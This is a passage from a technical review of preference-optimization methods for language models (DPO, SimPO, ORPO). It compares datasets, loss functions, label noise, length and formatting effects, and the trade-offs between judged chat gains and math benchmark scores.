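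When Lambert and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with their best Tülu 3 data mix, the average score rose by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 at 70B. They suggest that the 70B model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from weaker models. In another experiment that supports this, they kept the prompts of three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback, but generated new answers with a newer pool of models and had GPT-4o label them. DPO on the new pairs beat DPO on the original pairs. The change of judge probably contributed little, since training on labels from five different judges gave average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

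The 1.5-point difference between the two model sizes is weaker evidence. The Tülu 3 mixes contain four to five times as many pairs as UltraFeedback, and Lambert and colleagues found that more distinct prompts improved results. The 70B mix was also larger than the 8B mix (334,302 pairs against 271,409). Because the best learning rate at 70B depended on the data, using a single rate could have favoured one dataset.

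By contrast, the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues holds that a gap in quality between two weak answers is enough for a model to improve. Supervised fine-tuning on the weak chosen answers from UltraFeedback lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which starts at 57.2, on the Qwen pairs from the earlier comparison with SimPO and on two weaker sets. In all three sets, the larger of two small models wrote the chosen answers, without a judge.

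| Source of the pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | several models, many of them stronger | 63.0 |

Geng and colleagues tuned their own run and compared it with a checkpoint that Ai2 had already released, so the top score shows that weak pairs can match Tülu 3's data but doesn't show that they are better.

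They then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o graded samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The Tülu model's final score rose with the gap between the two models' average grades until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers further helped little once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained.

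The hypothesis has two kinds of exception. The 1.5B model's answers gave a smaller gain than expected from their gap, probably because that model was 11.4 points worse than the Tülu model. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Both answers in those pairs became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu model was unlearning good behaviour.

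The two accounts are therefore compatible. A strong model may learn little from answers much worse than its own, but learn well from answers near its own level when one is clearly better than the other. UltraFeedback's answers may be much worse than a 70B model's. The experiments on the 21 datasets all used an 8B model, so they don't test this explanation at 70B.

### What the pairs teach

#### Whose answers they are

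The advantage of on-policy data comes partly from the loss. If training makes a token in a rejected answer ten times less probable, Δ grows by 2.3 nats, whether the probability falls from 0.3 to 0.03 or from 0.001 to 0.0001. But the first drop changes what the model writes at that point in about 27% of samples, and the second in less than 0.1%. Answers from other models contain more tokens that the trained model would hardly ever choose, so more of the margin can come from changes that barely affect its output.

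In *CroCo* (2026), the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. When it trained on answers from another model, aya-3B, its gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to who wrote the answers rather than to their quality. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, since a 3B model's answers may also be worse or have a smaller quality gap within each pair. Off-policy data can still work well, as the Tülu model gained 6.2 points from Qwen's answers.

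Developers can also mix the model's own answers with answers from other sources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* recommends considering a batch of the model's own answers, generated before training, because fully online methods need a judge throughout the run. Lambert and colleagues found that adding pairs with one answer from their SFT model improved the average score. Their final 8B mix includes 19,444 of these on-policy pairs, about 7% of the total. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the range of answers a sampler can produce affects which solutions DPO can reach, and that frequent good answers strengthen the gradient.

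#### Length and other habits

DPO can exaggerate any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning of the original model on the three-heading answers lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed it, to 6.1.

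Length can work in the same way, and its effect depends on the starting model. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, training on UltraFeedback more than doubled the average length of Zephyr's answers, from 824 characters to 1,903, but shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 1,924 to 1,605. A loss that corrects for length may therefore have much more to correct on one model than on another.

#### Wrong labels

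Suppose a quarter of the labels in a group of similar pairs are wrong. At the start, every pair has the same weight, so the wrong labels cancel a third of the right ones and halve the overall push on the margin. As with raters who disagree, the opposing pushes eventually balance, here at a margin of ln 3 / β. That is 11 nats for β = 0.1 and 110 nats for β = 0.01, and a short run may never reach the larger margin. Label noise therefore limits the margin much as a higher β does, and the best β for a clean dataset may be too high for a noisy one.

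Real datasets may contain a lot of noise. Djuhera and colleagues checked five preference datasets with an independent reward model, and in four of them its scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's errors, and others involve answers of nearly equal quality.

Correcting preference labels does not always help. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger Qwen model's response as the better one in each pair, which matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. Changing the ranking model made a bigger difference for Meng and colleagues. When they ranked Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers with ArmoRM instead of PairRM, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. This gain was larger than SimPO's lead over DPO on that model with PairRM.

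### What a dataset ranking measures

Ivison and colleagues made an early case that data matters more than the loss. They started from an SFT model with an average score of 56.8 and ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, which gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0. The gains were mainly in instruction following and truthfulness, while factual knowledge hardly changed. Lambert, a co-author, concluded in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that loss variants usually differ less than popular datasets do.

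Djuhera and colleagues extended the comparison to eight models in November 2025. The table shows how the average over 14 tests changed for three of the datasets. ORPO here is a dataset that shares its name with the loss.

| Starting model | Tülu 3's data | ORPO | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Apertus-8B | +2.8 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
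| OLMo-2-7B | +3.2 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| SmolLM-3-3B | +4.3 | −0.9 | +2.9 |
| Instella-3B | +2.1 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| SmolLM-2-1.7B | +1.3 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +4.3 | +2.4 | +3.3 |

Tülu 3's data ranks first on all eight models. UltraFeedback ranks above the ORPO data on all four models with 3B parameters or fewer, but on only one of the four larger models.

Djuhera and colleagues kept each model's hyperparameters fixed across datasets, which may favour Tülu 3's data. They trained the Llama and Qwen models with the Tülu 3 recipe, which Ai2 had developed alongside that data. The settings for OLMo-2-7B came from a project whose preference data Ai2 built in nearly the same way as Tülu 3's. A fixed number of epochs also gives larger datasets more training. Tülu 3's data takes about four times as many steps as UltraFeedback and seven times as many as ORPO's 40,000 pairs.

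Extra training steps alone probably don't explain why Tülu 3's data leads. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing the existing answers in more ways, and the average score stayed about the same. But the experiment doesn't show how UltraFeedback would do at another learning rate, and the best rate can change with the dataset. The ranking identifies the best dataset for someone who will use these settings unchanged. Ranking the datasets themselves would require a small search over settings for each one.

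Djuhera and colleagues also combined the best pairs from all five datasets into UltraMix. Their initial version, which kept only well-written prompts and labels consistent with the reward model's scores, beat Tülu 3's data by 0.2 points on Llama. After they added more mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs, the lead grew to 2.1 points, with 30% fewer pairs than Tülu 3's data. They chose these additions after seeing where the initial version was weak on the same 14 tests used to measure the lead, so the final lead may partly reflect tuning to those tests.

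### When chat improves and mathematics gets worse

A model can improve greatly in judged chat and become worse at mathematics. Meng and colleagues tested their tuned models on GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
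| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% |

An average can hide such losses. DPO raised Mistral-Base's average over six fixed-answer tests from 57.3 to 59.2 even though its GSM8K score fell, because its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose 12.7 points.

Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes: the training data, the hyperparameters, a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing, and a loss that widens the margin without making good answers more probable. ORPO's better results are consistent with the last cause, since its loss includes a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. Adding such a term to SimPO in a later experiment raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

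Their later runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct point to the learning rate. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1e-6 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At a learning rate of 5e-7, the model got two thirds of the chat gain and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. Tuning on AlpacaEval 2 alone would lead to choosing 1e-6, which lost 21 points. These runs tested GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, and the loss at 1e-6 was larger than under the original procedure, which included them. The original test format is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

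The starting model matters here too. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 87.4% on GSM8K before preference optimization, 88.5% after DPO, and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO at three learning rates. Training on UltraFeedback does not always lower math scores either. In the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, length-normalized DPO on this dataset raised the Llama model's GSM8K score from 76.2% to 78.5%.

Preference training can raise win rates while scores on other benchmarks fall. DPO raised the 405B Tülu 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 30.4% to 49.8%, while its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. Ivison and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores kept rising during longer PPO training while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell, so this trade-off isn't specific to DPO.

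Averaging over many tests also dilutes a gain in chat. A 6.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 adds only about half a point to an average over 12 tests. A large enough chat gain can still make an improvement look more general than it is. The Tülu model trained on Qwen pairs gained 23.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, which accounts for about a third of its 6.2-point average gain over 11 tests.

### Length and style in judged scores

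The choice of chat score can also reverse a ranking. These results from Meng and colleagues are for Mistral-Instruct.

| Loss | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% | 16.3% | 1,808 |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 3,245 |
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% | 2,193 |

CPO beats DPO on the raw win rate and on Arena-Hard, but loses to it on the length-controlled win rate. CPO also beats SimPO on Arena-Hard, where its long answers probably help. SimPO's length-controlled win rate is 2.7 points below its raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct, although Meng and colleagues say it is consistently higher and take this as a sign that SimPO doesn't exploit length.

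The claim that better models and data shrink the differences between losses also depends on whether win rates are corrected for length. When ArmoRM ranked Llama-3-Instruct's answers, DPO and SimPO tied at a raw win rate of 47.5%. But DPO's answers were longer, and after the length correction SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2%. SimPO's corrected lead was therefore 5.5 points, up from 4.4 before ArmoRM was used.

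AlpacaEval 2's regression corrects for length but has no term for headings, lists or bold type, so a model that learns to use more of them can still score higher if the judge favors them. The bold-heading experiment shows how readily DPO can teach such a habit. The share of any published gain that comes from formatting is unknown. Formatting is unlikely to explain all of SimPO's gain, since its Gemma model also rose in the Chatbot Arena rankings, though human voters may share some of the judge's preferences.

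### Reading one claim closely

Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beats DPO by "up to 6.4 points" on AlpacaEval 2. That lead was with Mistral-Base, and the leads in the other three settings were smaller. To expect 6.4 points again, someone would need to match at least the starting model, the training data and the evaluation.

| What must match | In the original result | What happened when it differed |
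|---|---|---|
| Starting model and pairs | Mistral 7B after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat; UltraFeedback's original answers | Lead of 3.2 to 4.6 points on Gemma-2-9B-it with its own answers |
| DPO's search | β from 0.01 to 0.1 | Lead of at most 0.6 points on Mistral 7B when the search went down to 0.001 |
| DPO's treatment of length | Summed log-probabilities | Lead of 0.5 points over length-normalized DPO |
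| SimPO's settings | β = 2.0, γ = 1.6, learning rate 3e-7 | Lead of 1.7 points with γ = 0 |
| Test | Length-controlled win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Lead of 0.4 points on GSM8K and none on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge |

Some rows change more than one thing, so their effects can't be added together. But a single realistic change, such as length normalization or a lower β for DPO, removes most of the lead. With the same Mistral model and UltraFeedback pairs, and a DPO baseline tuned to β = 0.001, the expected lead on AlpacaEval 2 is less than a point.
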